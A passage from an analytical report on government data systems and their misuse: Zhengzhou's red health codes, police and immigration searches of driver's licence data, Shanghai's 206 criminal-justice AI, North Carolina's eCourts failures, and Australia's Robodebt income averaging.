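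The assistants could collect much more sensitive material than the systems they replace, because people tell a chatbot whatever is on their minds, not only the facts a form requires. The hub already connects police and health data systems. Someone who tells a sleep assistant about her drinking or depression would want to know that the police can't look it up, and that depends on separate storage and access rules, which the launch report doesn't describe.

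### Red codes in Zhengzhou

During the pandemic, City Brain also supplied computing power and coordinated data for Hangzhou's health code, a coloured square on a phone that determined where the phone's owner could go. The political scientist Patricia Thornton explains in *Grid Meets Web* that Hangzhou and Shenzhen each built such a code in February 2020, and other cities soon followed. Green allowed free movement, yellow meant a week of isolation, and red meant two weeks of quarantine. No law required people to have a code, but they couldn't board a train or enter most public places without showing one.

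The colour depended partly on what people reported about themselves and partly on location data, such as the codes they scanned at entrances. Local governments added their own data and could change the rules for assigning colours. Officials in Suzhou, for example, had Alibaba's engineers alter the software to track chosen groups. Thornton also cites a 2020 New York Times analysis that found the code built in Hangzhou sent users' locations and an identifying number to a server that the police controlled.

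Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, had its own health code, separate from City Brain. In April 2022, four rural banks in the province shut their online services, and customers from all over China couldn't withdraw their savings. In late May, some of them protested outside the banking regulator's office in Zhengzhou. In June, others who were planning to go found that their codes had turned red. Several told Luo (2022) that their codes had been green when they left home and turned red when they scanned in at the city's main railway station.

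People who had stayed at home also got red codes. A woman in Qingdao, hundreds of kilometres away, told the Shanghai news site Sixth Tone that she scanned a Zhengzhou code on June 11 and got a red result, and that her own city's code turned red a week later. Another woman told the site that the codes of four relatives on her household registration had turned red along with hers, which suggests that somebody had matched the list of depositors against household records (*Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*).

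Depositors, rather than an audit or regulator, exposed the misuse by complaining online and to reporters. The story became national news, and on June 17 the party's discipline authorities in Zhengzhou opened an investigation. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports the findings they published five days later. Officials had turned the codes of 1,317 bank customers red for reasons unrelated to the epidemic. Of these customers, 446 had scanned a code after arriving in Henan, and the other 871 weren't in the province.

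Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, the head and deputy head of the social governance department at the city's epidemic command centre, made the decision. They gave the job to Zhao Yong and Chen Chong, officials responsible for social stability and health code management, and to Yang Yaohuan, a deputy manager at the city's big data company. The investigators called it a typical abuse of power. The authorities dismissed Feng from his party and government posts and demoted Zhang, who also received a serious warning from the party. Chen received a serious demerit, a formal mark against an official, and Zhao and Yang received ordinary demerits.

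These penalties were disciplinary, and the findings did not establish how the officials had obtained the banks' customer details. Chen Zhi, a lawyer in Shanghai, told Sixth Tone that the banks should be held responsible for disclosing them, and that any legal liability would depend on a further investigation by the police or supervisory bodies. One Zhengzhou resident filed an administrative petition against the province's health committee after having a red code for three days.

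### Why nobody refused

A red code suited the officials because it restricted people without a hearing. During an epidemic, missing one infected traveller can do great harm, so a health office may reasonably confine people on weak evidence. Police who want to keep a protester out of a city ought to need a legal ground and evidence about that person. Feng's department used the health code to confine people for public order purposes on the health office's low standard of proof. A guard at a station gate could see that a code was red but not why.

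Investigators found that the five had broken Henan's existing regulations on managing and changing health codes. The misuse also required several people to take part, which normally offers some protection because any of them can refuse. But separate approvals help only if the people giving them decide independently. If an improper order needs approval from three officials, and each would independently refuse it 40% of the time, it gets through about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If all three do what a common superior wants, and the superior wants the order approved, it always gets through, and requiring a fourth such official to approve it makes no difference.

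Zhengzhou was close to the second situation. Besides his job in the epidemic command centre, Feng was executive deputy head of the city's political and legal affairs commission, the party body that oversees the police, prosecutors and courts. The commission is also responsible for preventing unrest, and the director of its stability department was one of the men who carried out the order. So the official who wanted the protest stopped could also give orders about the health code, and the people able to change it were his subordinates or worked for a company that served the city. A technician who objected would have had to complain to the hierarchy that had sent the instruction.

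Privacy rules that only require departments to stay within their own mandates are weak here, because a senior official can hold two mandates at once. Feng didn't need to request the health office's data as an outsider would. An operator outside the city's chain of command would have been a better safeguard, as would letting people see a record of who had changed their code and why.

The same hierarchy did act quickly once the story was out, and Feng lost his posts much sooner than San Diego lost its plate readers. But it acted because of publicity, and the investigating body belonged to the same city's party organisation. That body held no one above Feng responsible, and several depositors told Sixth Tone they weren't convinced.

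Depositors' codes began turning red again in early July, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). An official on the city's hotline confirmed that the authorities had received reports of this, according to Feng Hao's *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* (2022). The cause may have been a technical fault, but many people said their codes turned green as soon as they phoned to complain, which made them more suspicious. That month several thousand depositors gathered in Zhengzhou outside a branch of the central bank, where police and men in white shirts beat many of them. China stopped requiring health codes in most places that December.

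## Driver's license photos searched by police and immigration officers

Health codes gave officials in Zhengzhou power over the bank depositors because it was hard to go anywhere without one. In much of the United States, a driver's license is nearly as necessary. To get one, a person gives the state her name, her address and a photograph of her face, and police and immigration officers have used all three.

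### From a photo to a list of candidates

State licensing offices adopted face recognition to stop people from holding two licenses. A driver with a suspended license might apply again under an alias, for example, or a fraudster might apply in a victim's name. In *Data Privacy*, Berntsen described how Washington State's Department of Licensing, which she directed, looks for such applicants.

A clerk photographs the applicant. Software measures features that rarely change, such as the eye sockets and cheekbones, and turns them into a set of numbers called a template. The software compares this template with those of all other photos on file and scores each pair for similarity. Trained staff look at the closest pairs, some of which have an innocent explanation, such as a name change or a twin. If they suspect fraud, they investigate, and the applicant can respond before the department acts.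 The department can suspend a license for up to 364 days. It refers a case to the state police only if there are at least three victims and losses of more than $5,000.

From 2016 to 2018 the department handled about 5.7 million applications and renewals, opened 2,452 investigations, suspended 482 licences and referred nine cases to the police. About four in five investigations led to no suspension. A licensing office can tolerate this because it can easily reach applicants, who can explain, for example, that they have a twin.

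Police can use the same software to identify a stranger. A detective submits a picture, such as a still from a shop's camera, and the software compares the picture's template with every driver's and returns a list of candidates ranked by score.

### One comparison or ten million

Checking one person against one licence takes a single comparison. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. Someone who presents another person's licence at a counter then has a one-in-a-million chance of passing. A search of a state with 10 million drivers makes 10 million comparisons, so the expected number of wrong people is:

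10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

Such a search has about a one in 22,000 chance of returning no wrong person. If the man in the picture has a licence in that state and the software finds him, he is one of about 11 candidates. If he comes from another state, all ten candidates are innocent, and the list may look much the same to the detective.

A human check is also less reliable here than with number plates. Anyone can spot a wrong digit in a misread plate, but the ten wrong candidates are the drivers, out of 10 million, whom the software rates most similar to the suspect, so they are hard to rule out by eye. The detective needs other evidence, such as where each candidate was that day.

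The licensing office has the same problem on a larger scale. If it compared 2 million applications a year with 10 million photos each, it would get 20 million false matches at that error rate. It therefore needs a much stricter threshold, which will miss some duplicates. A detective with one blurred picture of a killer may prefer a looser threshold, so a single shared setting would work badly for one of them. The European Union's shared biometric matching service also faces this problem with its own databases.

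### How the searches spread

By 2016, 16 states let the FBI compare suspects' faces with licence photos, so it could search the photos of about 64 million Americans. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported these figures, and Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology repeated them in a study excerpted in beSpacific's *Report*. When the center included state and local police in its own count, it found more than 117 million adults in police face recognition networks, which drew on licence photos from 26 states (Georgetown Law, *Half of All American Adults are in a Police Face Recognition Database*, 2016).

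By 2022, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had also run face searches on the licence photos of about 32% of American adults and had access to the licence data of three in four, according to the Center on Privacy & Technology's *American Dragnet*. The center reissued the study in 2025 without new findings.

### Four ways to control a search

Some states had no specific rule for these searches. WJCT's *ICE Uses Facial Recognition To Sift State Driver's License Records, Researchers Say* describes about a dozen state documents, which show that ICE often only had to fill in a form. Some of the documents referred to an administrative subpoena, which an agency issues itself, and none mentioned a search warrant. Alvaro Bedoya, then the head of the Georgetown center, said that ICE was relying on an old law, passed before face recognition was in use, directing licensing offices to cooperate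 with law enforcement.

Agencies can also sign agreements with each other. In 2005 the Massachusetts State Police and the state's Registry of Motor Vehicles agreed to work together on homeland security and on criminal investigations related to motor vehicles, according to documents in the ACLU of Massachusetts' *DOT facial recognition response* (2018). Drivers have no part in such agreements and may never hear of them. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Facial Recognition & COPLINK at the Northampton PD*, the registry ran face searches for police and immigration agencies hundreds of times a year, and the public learned this only after the ACLU sued for the records.

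Washington State tried stricter contracts for its ordinary driver and plate database. In 2018 it asked nine Homeland Security agencies to sign terms that prohibited immigration-related use, and seven declined. Such contracts also depend on users being honest about their purpose. In July 2025 the television station King 5 found that ICE had been using the database to make immigration arrests, and the state said that ICE had lied about its purpose. The state closed ICE's accounts the next month, after officers had arrested several people.

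Washington has a stronger control on face searches, because its licensing department runs them itself and no outside body can search the face database. If staff find a match for the police, they hand over the person's name, photo, date of birth, licence number and issue date. This keeps detectives from browsing, but the staff know about faces and aren't well placed to judge whether a detective has a good reason to search. State law therefore also requires a court order, and it lets the department disclose results to a federal agency only where federal law specifically requires it, according to the Washington State Legislature. AAMVA, the licensing offices' national association, suggests a weaker rule. Its *Facial Recognition Program Model Legislation* would let an office give results to criminal justice agencies for "authorized purposes" without a court order.

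### The Massachusetts law

The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 220* replaced the state's informal arrangement when it took effect in July 2021. Police who want a face search must send a written request to the registry, the state police or the FBI. They normally need a court order, which a judge can grant if "specific and articulable facts" give reasonable grounds to think the result would be relevant to a criminal investigation or would reduce a substantial risk of harm. This standard is lower than the probable cause needed for a search warrant. Police can search without an order to identify a dead person, or in an emergency if they write down why they can't wait.

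They must also record who asked, why, which database they searched and how many matches came back. The state publishes these records every year. The Massachusetts Executive Office of Public Safety and Security's *Facial Recognition Annual Report* (2024) lists 45 requests over 13 months, of which 14 returned one potential match each. The report's summary gives 37 searches under court orders and seven in urgent circumstances, a total of only 44. The list breaks down differently: 37 requests were in writing, seven concerned a dead person, and one, from a local detective, concerned a fraudulent licence and has no written request. The law's exemption for investigating identity documents covers only the state police.

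More than half of the requests concerned theft, fraud or break-ins, and one was for shoplifting. Only two were for homicide and one for rape. The law requires a reason for a search but doesn't limit searches to serious crimes. Police may also accept a match made by someone else, such as a shop's security firm, if no public official knowingly sought it in breach of the law.

The court order hasn't made searches impractical. Police made eight requests in the first year and 14 in the second, before the rise to 45, all well below the hundreds of searches a year before the law. As of August 2026, a bill to have one state police group run all face searches had been waiting in a House committee since October 2025 (Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.4640* (2025)).

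### The way around the face database

These rules cover face searches, but immigration officers can find many drivers without a face search. Nlets, a non-profit network managed by state police agencies, connects licensing databases with about 18,000 law enforcement agencies. A police officer in Arizona who stops a Californian driver can query California's computers through Nlets and get a reply in a second or two. Traffic officers need this service, but ICE can use it too.

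In the year to October 2025, Nlets carried more than 290 million queries for licensing data. ICE made 292,114 of them, and Homeland Security Investigations, an ICE branch that the figures list separately, made another 605,116, according to Senator Ron Wyden's office (2025). Forty-one states share licence photos this way. An agent gets one driver's photo at a time rather than searching every face in the state, but can then run that photo through other software. ICE told a court in 2019 that it used licence photos in face recognition searches. In 2025 Wyden and other Democrats in Congress wrote that it was unclear whether ICE was doing so with Mobile Fortify, its face recognition app for agents in the field.

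Immigration agents often need only a license plate to look someone up. According to the UW Center for Human Rights' *Roadside Assist* (2026), agents have testified that they drive to areas they consider "target rich", look up the plates of cars they see and check the owners' names against federal records. They can stop the driver within minutes, though the plate identifies the car's owner, who may not be driving.

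Washington's experience shows how hard it is to keep licensing data from immigration officers. The state has issued licences regardless of citizenship since 1993, and since 2019 it has barred its agencies from helping with civil immigration enforcement. After a 2018 data-sharing scandal, the licensing department also stopped asking applicants for their place of birth. But its records still included names and home addresses, which were enough for an arrest. In November 2025 the state blocked ICE's deportation branch from getting its licensing data through Nlets, but left access open for Homeland Security Investigations and Customs and Border Protection (CBP).

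The arrests continued. Each agency that uses Nlets has a nine-character code, and University of Washington researchers found that agents had switched to codes the state hadn't blocked. Angelina Godoy, director of the university's human rights center, compared it to borrowing a friend's Netflix account (FOX 13 Seattle's *UW report says Washington driver data was used in 58 immigration arrests*). By November 11, 2026, the UW Center for Human Rights (2026) had verified 406 immigration arrests that followed searches of Washington's plate records under 44 different codes. That was up from 64 in late July, although some of the increase may come from researchers finding more cases rather than agents making more arrests.

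Wyden and his colleagues gave three reasons why state limits on sharing drivers' data fail. The limits often apply to the licensing office, but the state police run the connection to Nlets. They restrict employees, but computers answer the queries. They also forbid sharing for immigration enforcement, but federal queries come without a stated purpose. In November 2025, Nlets knew of only four states that had blocked ICE: Illinois, New York, Massachusetts and Minnesota. Maryland has since passed its own law, but agents were still using its drivers' records for stops and arrests, according to a report covered by Zawodny (2026) in *Maryland blocked sharing driver data sharing with ICE*.

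The lawmakers recommended blocking the whole Department of Homeland Security and having state employees review its requests. That would stop agents from getting around a block by switching codes within the department, but it would also slow legitimate work. Federal agencies queried Washington's data almost 2.7 million times in the first 11 months of 2025, and many of those queries were document checks at the Canadian border. If agents elsewhere couldn't use the border posts' codes, a state could leave those codes open and review requests made with the others.

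Even a complete block wouldn't protect data that a state has already sent to a national database. In August 2026 the federal government demanded the records of more than 17 million commercial drivers from AAMVA, partly for immigration enforcement, and threatened to end AAMVA's federal funding. Twenty-one states and the District of Columbia sued, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump administration demands access to Commercial Driver License Information System* (2026). *As California debated sharing data on drivers* (Fry and Johnson, 2026) reports that California's legislators had meanwhile voted to share more license data with AAMVA.

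### Britain's driving licence database

In Britain, the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, included a provision to widen police access to the at least 52 million driver records kept by the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA). Critics said this would turn the DVLA's photos into a face recognition database, according to Computer Weekly's *Driving licence data could be used for police facial recognition*. The Home Office called the claim incorrect, and the DVLA said the shared data would not include drivers' facial images (GB News' *New driving law could see millions of motorists' information handed over*).

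In March 2026 Baroness Doocey proposed an amendment that would have explicitly banned face searches of DVLA data. In the debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), supporters warned of a "honeypot" for criminals and hostile states. The House of Lords rejected the amendment by 123 votes to 40, according to Biometric Update's *UK Lords reject bid to block police facial recognition searches*. If the government had no plans for such searches, the ban would have restricted it little, though ministers may have wanted to settle the matter in a wider law on biometrics.

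The bill became law on April 29, 2026, and its provisions on access to driver records have since taken effect. Chief officers are responsible for training and authorising the people who look up records, and a code of practice governs their use. The Act contains no explicit ban to back the government's assurance about faces. On November 4 the Home Office announced plans for a law specifically on police face recognition and for a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules (*Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). Parliament has not yet passed that law.

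### Solved cases and lost trust

The police have a strong case for searching license photos in some investigations. Three of the seven Massachusetts searches to identify a dead person returned a potential match, which may have let a family learn what had happened. The homicide and rape investigations produced one potential match each. But the state doesn't publish the outcomes, so its reports don't show how many of the 14 candidates were the right person, or whether detectives would have found them anyway.

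The Home Office credits fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests in six months. These arrests are weak evidence for searching licence photos, because the cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, which is much smaller than a database of every driver.

But a licence is meant to bring drivers into a system that tests and identifies them. Harrison Rudolph of the Georgetown center called it "a huge bait and switch" to invite undocumented people to apply and then let ICE search their photos (Common Dreams, 2019). In Washington, many immigrants say they are afraid to drive, which keeps them from work, school and medical care. Some will presumably drive without a licence instead, making the roads less safe and the database less useful to the police. Taxpayers have a similar reason to worry when immigration officers seek tax records.

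The size of this effect is uncertain. The Washington researchers have counted arrests, but not the people who never applied. States could estimate that number by comparing first-time applications before and after the arrests became widely known, in areas with many immigrants and areas with few. Changes in immigration would make the result harder to interpret, since fewer new arrivals also mean fewer applications.

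Face searches under a court order are much easier to justify than open access to drivers' records. A detective with a picture of a suspect can explain to a judge why she needs a name, and judging by the Massachusetts figures, this extra step seems manageable. In most states, an agent can still check every van outside a building supplies shop without anyone's approval, even though he has no particular suspect.

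## Shanghai's 206 System: one program for police, prosecutors and courts

A court order limits the police only if the judge is free to refuse it. A licensing office that shares a system with the police can ignore a bad police record or ask for a better one, but a criminal court has to decide whether the police and prosecutors have brought enough evidence to justify punishing someone. A judge who excludes a confession or acquits a defendant is telling other agencies that they got something wrong, and she may find that harder if she reads the case through the same software the police used to put it together.

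Police, prosecutors and judges in Shanghai have shared one AI program for criminal cases since 2017. The city's high court led the project with the software company iFlytek. The program is commonly called the 206 System after February 6, 2017, when the Communist Party's central political and legal affairs commission asked the court to develop it. The deputy head of the commission's counterpart in Zhengzhou was the official who misused the health codes. By April 2019 the program had helped with more than 31,000 criminal cases, according to China Daily's *Shanghai improves legal practice with intelligent system* (2019). The Chinese legal scholars Wu and Lin write in *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026) that Shanghai is expected to use it in all criminal cases.

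### How a case file moves through the program

More than 400 officials from the courts, the police and the procuratorate (China's prosecution service) advised about 300 iFlytek staff on the law, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China AI Justice Atlas* (2025). The developers turned the rules of evidence into automatic checks. China Daily reported in 2019 that the program contained guides to collecting evidence for 102 common types of case.

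For a burglary, a guide might call for the owner's statement, a valuation of the stolen goods, a fingerprint report and the record of the suspect's interview. The program flags any required item that is missing from the file. It also looks for gaps in the reasoning that links the evidence, according to Cui Yadong, president of the Shanghai Law Society. Such a gap would presumably include a witness statement that puts the suspect across the city at the time of the break-in. The program also suggests questions for police interviews and writes up the interview record afterwards.

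The file then goes electronically to the procuratorate and, if prosecutors charge the suspect, to the court. The program connects all the agencies' data, according to Global Times' *Shanghai uses artificial intelligence system to streamline justice*. In January 2019 a Shanghai court became the first to use the program formally at a trial. The system could transcribe the hearing and display evidence on screens in response to spoken commands (Sixth Tone, *Shanghai Court Adopts New AI Assistant*).

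Prosecutors in China recommend a sentence as well as a charge, so the program also searches past verdicts for similar cases and suggests a sentencing range. It considers more than 50 variables, including the suspect's work history and whether the victim has forgiven him. Judges can see sentencing suggestions too. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System* (Guo and Yang, 2025) describes another model, developed by Shanghai's high court, that uses 32 indicators to score how dangerous it would be to release a suspect before trial. Officials enter the facts, see the score and then decide whether to detain him.

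### Cooperating and checking

Article 140 of China's constitution makes the courts, procuratorates and police each responsible for their own part of a criminal case, and requires them to cooperate with and check one another. A shared program helps them cooperate, because officers learn early what a judge will want and prosecutors should have to send fewer files back.

The 206 System's effect on the checks depends on whether people still read the files themselves. Suppose that a police supervisor, a prosecutor and a judge each miss a serious flaw 20% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. All three will miss it in 0.8% of flawed files (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If software that also misses 20%, independently of them, is added and everyone reads as carefully as before, only 0.16% of flawed files get through. But if all three trust the software in a quarter of cases, about 5.1% get through,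 more than six times as many as with no software. The numbers are invented, but they show how a little shared reliance can cancel the benefit of an extra check.

Who sets the standard also matters. The high court led the project, which could have strengthened judges, because their demands now reach the police at the start of an investigation rather than only at trial. But police and prosecutors helped write the standard, and the officials who advised iFlytek came from the police, prosecutors and courts, with no defence lawyers among them. A judge who still has doubts about a complete file must also depart from a standard that her own superiors approved.

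### The case for the program

Official media said the program would address three causes of wrong verdicts: weak or illegal evidence, careless examination of it, and differences between the officials who handle cases. The argument is good, because police have more reason to force a confession when a confession alone can prove the case. If the software prompts for the fingerprint report and the valuation every time, the confession matters less.

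The high court tested an early version on 60 cases, including homicides, burglaries and telephone fraud, and said the software had correctly identified 48 flaws in the evidence (Zhou, 2017, *AI takes a look at legal evidence*). Technicians had first given it information from 17,000 documents from old cases. The test is decent evidence that the software can find gaps that people have left, but it doesn't show how many flaws the software missed or whether prosecutors and judges would have caught the same 48.

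Coerced confessions are a harder problem. In 2019 a Shanghai police officer claimed that the software made it impossible for police to omit or fabricate evidence. It can make omissions harder, because a missing document leaves a visible gap, but a forced confession can produce an interview record with all the expected answers. Since the program suggests the questions, a dishonest officer could even produce a more convincing record than before. A reviewer would need a recording of the whole interview to see what had happened.

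Shanghai could find out whether coercion has fallen. Courts in Anhui, Guizhou, Henan and other provinces have adopted similar iFlytek systems, presumably at different times, so researchers could compare the provinces before and after each adopted its system. They could count how often defendants withdraw confessions at trial, how often judges exclude confessions and how often higher courts overturn convictions. Fewer exclusions could mean either that police had stopped forcing confessions or that judges had stopped checking for coercion.

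The claim about more even sentences has better support. Wu and Lin found signs that the program made sentencing more consistent and reduced arbitrary detention. Two people who commit the same theft should get roughly the same punishment, but a judge with a large caseload can't remember how a hundred colleagues have ruled. Comparing cases with past verdicts, however, also repeats whatever was wrong with those verdicts. If judges used to treat people without steady jobs more harshly, a model that considers work history will consistently recommend that they keep doing so.

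### What happened in practice

*Access to technology, access to justice* (2025), a longer article by Wu and Lin, examines three uses of the program. It draws on fieldwork and on data from Shanghai's procuratorate that outsiders rarely see. Cases with AI assistance took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support, compared with 65.6% of those made without it.

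Judges turned down about 30% fewer recommendations when prosecutors used the software. The recommendations may have been better, or prosecutors may have used the software mostly for simple cases, in which judges would have agreed anyway. A more worrying possibility for the courts is that judges consulted the same program as prosecutors. Both would then see a similar number, and their agreement would be weak evidence that it was right. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving prosecutors the software's suggestion in randomly chosen cases and hiding it from judges until they had written down their own sentence.

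The fieldwork gives some reason to take the worrying explanation seriously. Once prosecutors had seen the program's recommendation, they found it very hard to depart from it, even when the facts might have justified a different sentence. Psychologists call this anchoring, and there is no obvious reason judges would be immune to it.

Elsewhere in China, software puts more direct pressure on the discretion of judges and prosecutors. The high court in neighbouring Jiangsu has a platform that compares each sentence with a predicted one and issues a warning when the gap exceeds a fixed threshold. Jiangsu's procuratorate has a system that tracks the number and quality of each prosecutor's cases, and managers can use the results when deciding promotions. A warning might catch a careless or corrupt sentence, but it also gives a judge with an unusual case a reason to choose the usual punishment.

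The program also makes errors harder to correct. Wu and Lin describe it as a ready excuse, because an official can blame a bad sentence on the algorithm, its developer or whoever relied on it. This is the problem of many hands again, but here the prosecutor and the judge are supposed to be separate people with separate duties.

The defence is in the worst position to notice a mistake. Defence lawyers can't use the program or challenge its algorithms, which the companies protect as trade secrets, and they often don't know that officials are using it. In China, 87% of criminal cases go through a procedure in which a suspect admits guilt in return for leniency. A prosecutor may show the suspect the program's predicted sentence, perhaps three to five years, and offer to recommend the lower end if he pleads guilty. The suspect's lawyer can't run the same search with the facts described differently.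 After a guilty plea, the court is also less likely to test the evidence thoroughly at trial.

In its 2022 guidance, China's Supreme People's Court told judges that AI must not decide cases in their place, that the person who decides remains accountable, and that users may opt out. The guidance is not an enforceable regulation, and it leaves open whether courts must disclose their use of AI to the parties. In March 2026 the court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated to the national legislature that AI must stay "assistive", according to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026). Keeping the final decision with the judge is necessary, but it does little to limit the system's influence if she has already seen its number.

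### North Carolina's dead warrants

Courts can lose control of a shared system even if it doesn't use AI. In February 2023, North Carolina began replacing its paper files and ageing mainframe computers with eCourts, a set of online records for courts, police and jails. Tyler Technologies, a Texas company, supplied it under a ten-year contract worth $100 million. Its Odyssey program manages cases, and its eWarrants program holds arrest warrants. When a judge dismisses a charge or a defendant posts bail, the records in the two programs have to match, or an officer may arrest someone on a warrant that is no longer valid.

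Kevin Spruill of Raleigh says officers arrested him three times in 2023 on a single warrant that police had already served. The warrant still appeared in eWarrants, and each time he needed hours to convince the officers that the record was wrong (Hewlett, 2026, *The Company That Built eCourts Will Pay North Carolinians for Problems*). Timia Chaplin, one of the first people to sue, said police rearrested her on charges that a court had dismissed nearly a month earlier.

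The court administration logged more than 573 software defects in the weeks after the launch, according to The Assembly, a North Carolina news magazine. Later that year, eight days before Mecklenburg County, which includes Charlotte, switched over, its chief district judge at the time, Elizabeth Trosch, warned of a problem between eWarrants and Odyssey. The county went ahead, and within four days its jail had held 66 people longer than it should have. Several American counties had already reported similar trouble after adopting Odyssey, and Shelby County, Tennessee, had settled a lawsuit over it for nearly $5 million.

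The state's prosecutors asked legislators to pause the expansion. The court administration, which had the final say, refused. Its director, Ryan Boyce, argued that every extra day on the old computers was riskier than the new system. He may have been right about the old computers, but people in the new counties bore the risk of the switch. Running a paper process alongside the software until the defects were fixed would have reduced that risk. The plaintiffs' *Complaint* (2023) made the same objection, accusing officials of launching "without any failsafe or alternative in place".

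The lawsuit shows how hard it is to hold anyone responsible. The plaintiffs dropped their claims against the court administration and court officials after the state's highest court extended immunity to court clerks. In 2025 a federal judge, William Osteen, dismissed the claims against Wake County's sheriff, who had immunity for any negligence in carrying out warrants, according to Insurance Journal (2025). He let the claims against Tyler and Mecklenburg's sheriff, Garry McFadden, proceed because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that both should have foreseen the problems. Defendants largely blamed human error, and Tyler told the court that the system "works as designed", according to Law360's *CHAPLIN et al v. ROWE et al*.

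Hewlett (2026) reported in *The eCourts Legal Saga May Be Over* that Tyler settled in September 2026, subject to a judge's approval. Tyler admits no wrongdoing but will create a fund for potentially hundreds of people who were wrongly arrested or held in jail too long. The claims against McFadden were still pending in June, according to The Assembly. The payments will help people like Spruill, but the settlement doesn't establish whether the fault lay in the software, its connection to the jails or the way clerks used it, which the next state to buy such a system would benefit from knowing.

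### What courts need of their own

North Carolina's courts did control the contract, so owning the system isn't enough. A court also needs to be able to correct a record and know that the correction has reached every police car and jail. Before launch, testers could follow an invented warrant from issue to arrest to dismissal and check what an officer would see at each stage. A signed release order should be enough to free someone even when the system shows otherwise. A chief judge who finds a fault like the one Trosch reported should have the power to delay the launch in her own county.

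The Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, published a guide in 2026 to help justice agencies decide whether to adopt AI. It advises them not to buy a system unless the vendor grants them rights over their data, the right to audit the system and the right to end the contract. For tools that could influence arrests, detention or sentences, it recommends testing by experts independent of both the vendor and the agency, and a record of every time someone overrides the software. It also advises agencies to get new approval before reusing data for another purpose.

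By these standards, a court would struggle to approve the 206 System as Wu and Lin describe it, because defendants can't contest a system they can't see. But the guide excludes ordinary databases, so it largely wouldn't cover eCourts, even though a wrong entry there put people in jail. It also asks one agency's head to approve a risky tool, while the agencies sharing a tool have several heads with different interests. A police chief's approval shouldn't count as the court's. The court needs its own test and a way to keep working if it refuses the tool, such as the right to receive the original documents without the software's flags and suggestions.

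Wu and Lin suggest that judges should form an initial opinion before consulting the software. The program could enforce this simply by hiding its suggested sentence until the judge has entered her own. A log of both numbers would show how often judges changed their minds, and in which direction.

They also want defence lawyers to have access to the tools. The Council on Criminal Justice's guide similarly calls for people to get meaningful information about how AI was used in their case, and a chance to challenge the result. In Shanghai, that could start with sharing the program's warnings. If it flagged a missing fingerprint report in March and the police added one in April, the defendant's lawyer should see both entries, because she may want to ask where the report came from.

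## Australia's Robodebt: tax records used to raise benefit debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme produced wrong results from accurate records, whereas the warrants that put people back in jail in North Carolina were out of date. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the federal government compared people's benefit records with their tax records and demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of them. Many owed less than the government claimed, or nothing.

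Three agencies took part. The Australian Taxation Office held the income figures. The Department of Human Services paid benefits through its Centrelink offices and collected debts. The Department of Social Services was in charge of benefits policy and the law behind it.

### How averaging invented debts

The tax office held yearly income figures, but benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. Human Services' software therefore divided the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights, a method known as income averaging, and compared the result with the income the person had reported. If the two differed, the department asked the person to explain, and without an explanation it could use the averaged figure to calculate a debt.

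Suppose, with invented figures, that a man has no income for 13 fortnights and receives a benefit of $500 in each. He then finds a job, earns $2,000 in each of the year's other 13 fortnights and claims nothing. The tax office correctly records an income of $26,000, which averages out at $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $150, the software calculates what he was due in each fortnight on the benefit as:

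$500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $75

He received $500, so he seems to owe $425 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,525 in all. In fact he owes nothing.

A woman who earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claimed the benefit for 13 of them and hid her wages really does owe $5,525. Her yearly income and benefit record are identical to the man's, so no software could tell the two apart from those records alone. Averaging can also miss real debts. Someone who is on the benefit all year and hides earnings of $300 in each of 13 fortnights is overpaid $975. Her income averages $150 a fortnight, the amount she is allowed to earn, so no debt appears.

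Averaging works for people with steady wages. Before 2015, Human Services rarely used it, and usually did so with the person's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme's data for the later public inquiry, wrote in Austaxpolicy that many people who don't work standard full-time hours are unlikely to have stable earnings. This is clearly true of students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

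A figure that is accurate for the agency that collected it can thus be wrong for another agency that borrows it, a problem that also affects citizenship records in the United States. Human Services had evidence of this before Robodebt began. In a 2014 analysis, just over 95% of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand. The analysis doesn't show how large the differences were or how many people owed nothing, but it was a strong reason not to proceed.

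The department later defended the scheme by pointing out that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate. The real error rate could have been much higher, because some of the debts that the department counted as successes were based on averaging.

### Faults that better data would not have fixed

The scheme also made people disprove the debt. Human Services had the legal power to get fortnightly pay records, but it left recipients to find the evidence themselves. In a 2015 pilot of 2,600 people, about 60% didn't respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than it had assumed.

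Averaging income was inaccurate and reversing the burden of proof was unfair, and each would have been a problem without the other. Combining them was much worse, because averaging produced false figures, which the department treated as debts when people did not respond. If the department had kept the burden of proof, the yearly income total would only have been a reason to investigate further.

The government collected the debts from people's later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts, and it paid private debt collectors on commission. A 2016 law removed the six-year time limit on recovering benefit debts and allowed the government to stop some debtors from leaving the country.

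In early 2017, after heavy criticism, the human services minister, Alan Tudge, made the system easier to use and required a manual step before staff calculated a debt by averaging. The main error remained, because an employee checking an averaged figure without payslips still could not tell what someone had earned in a given fortnight.

### The sums and the harm

The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. On average, it claimed about $4,100 from each person and recovered about $2,000 from each who paid.

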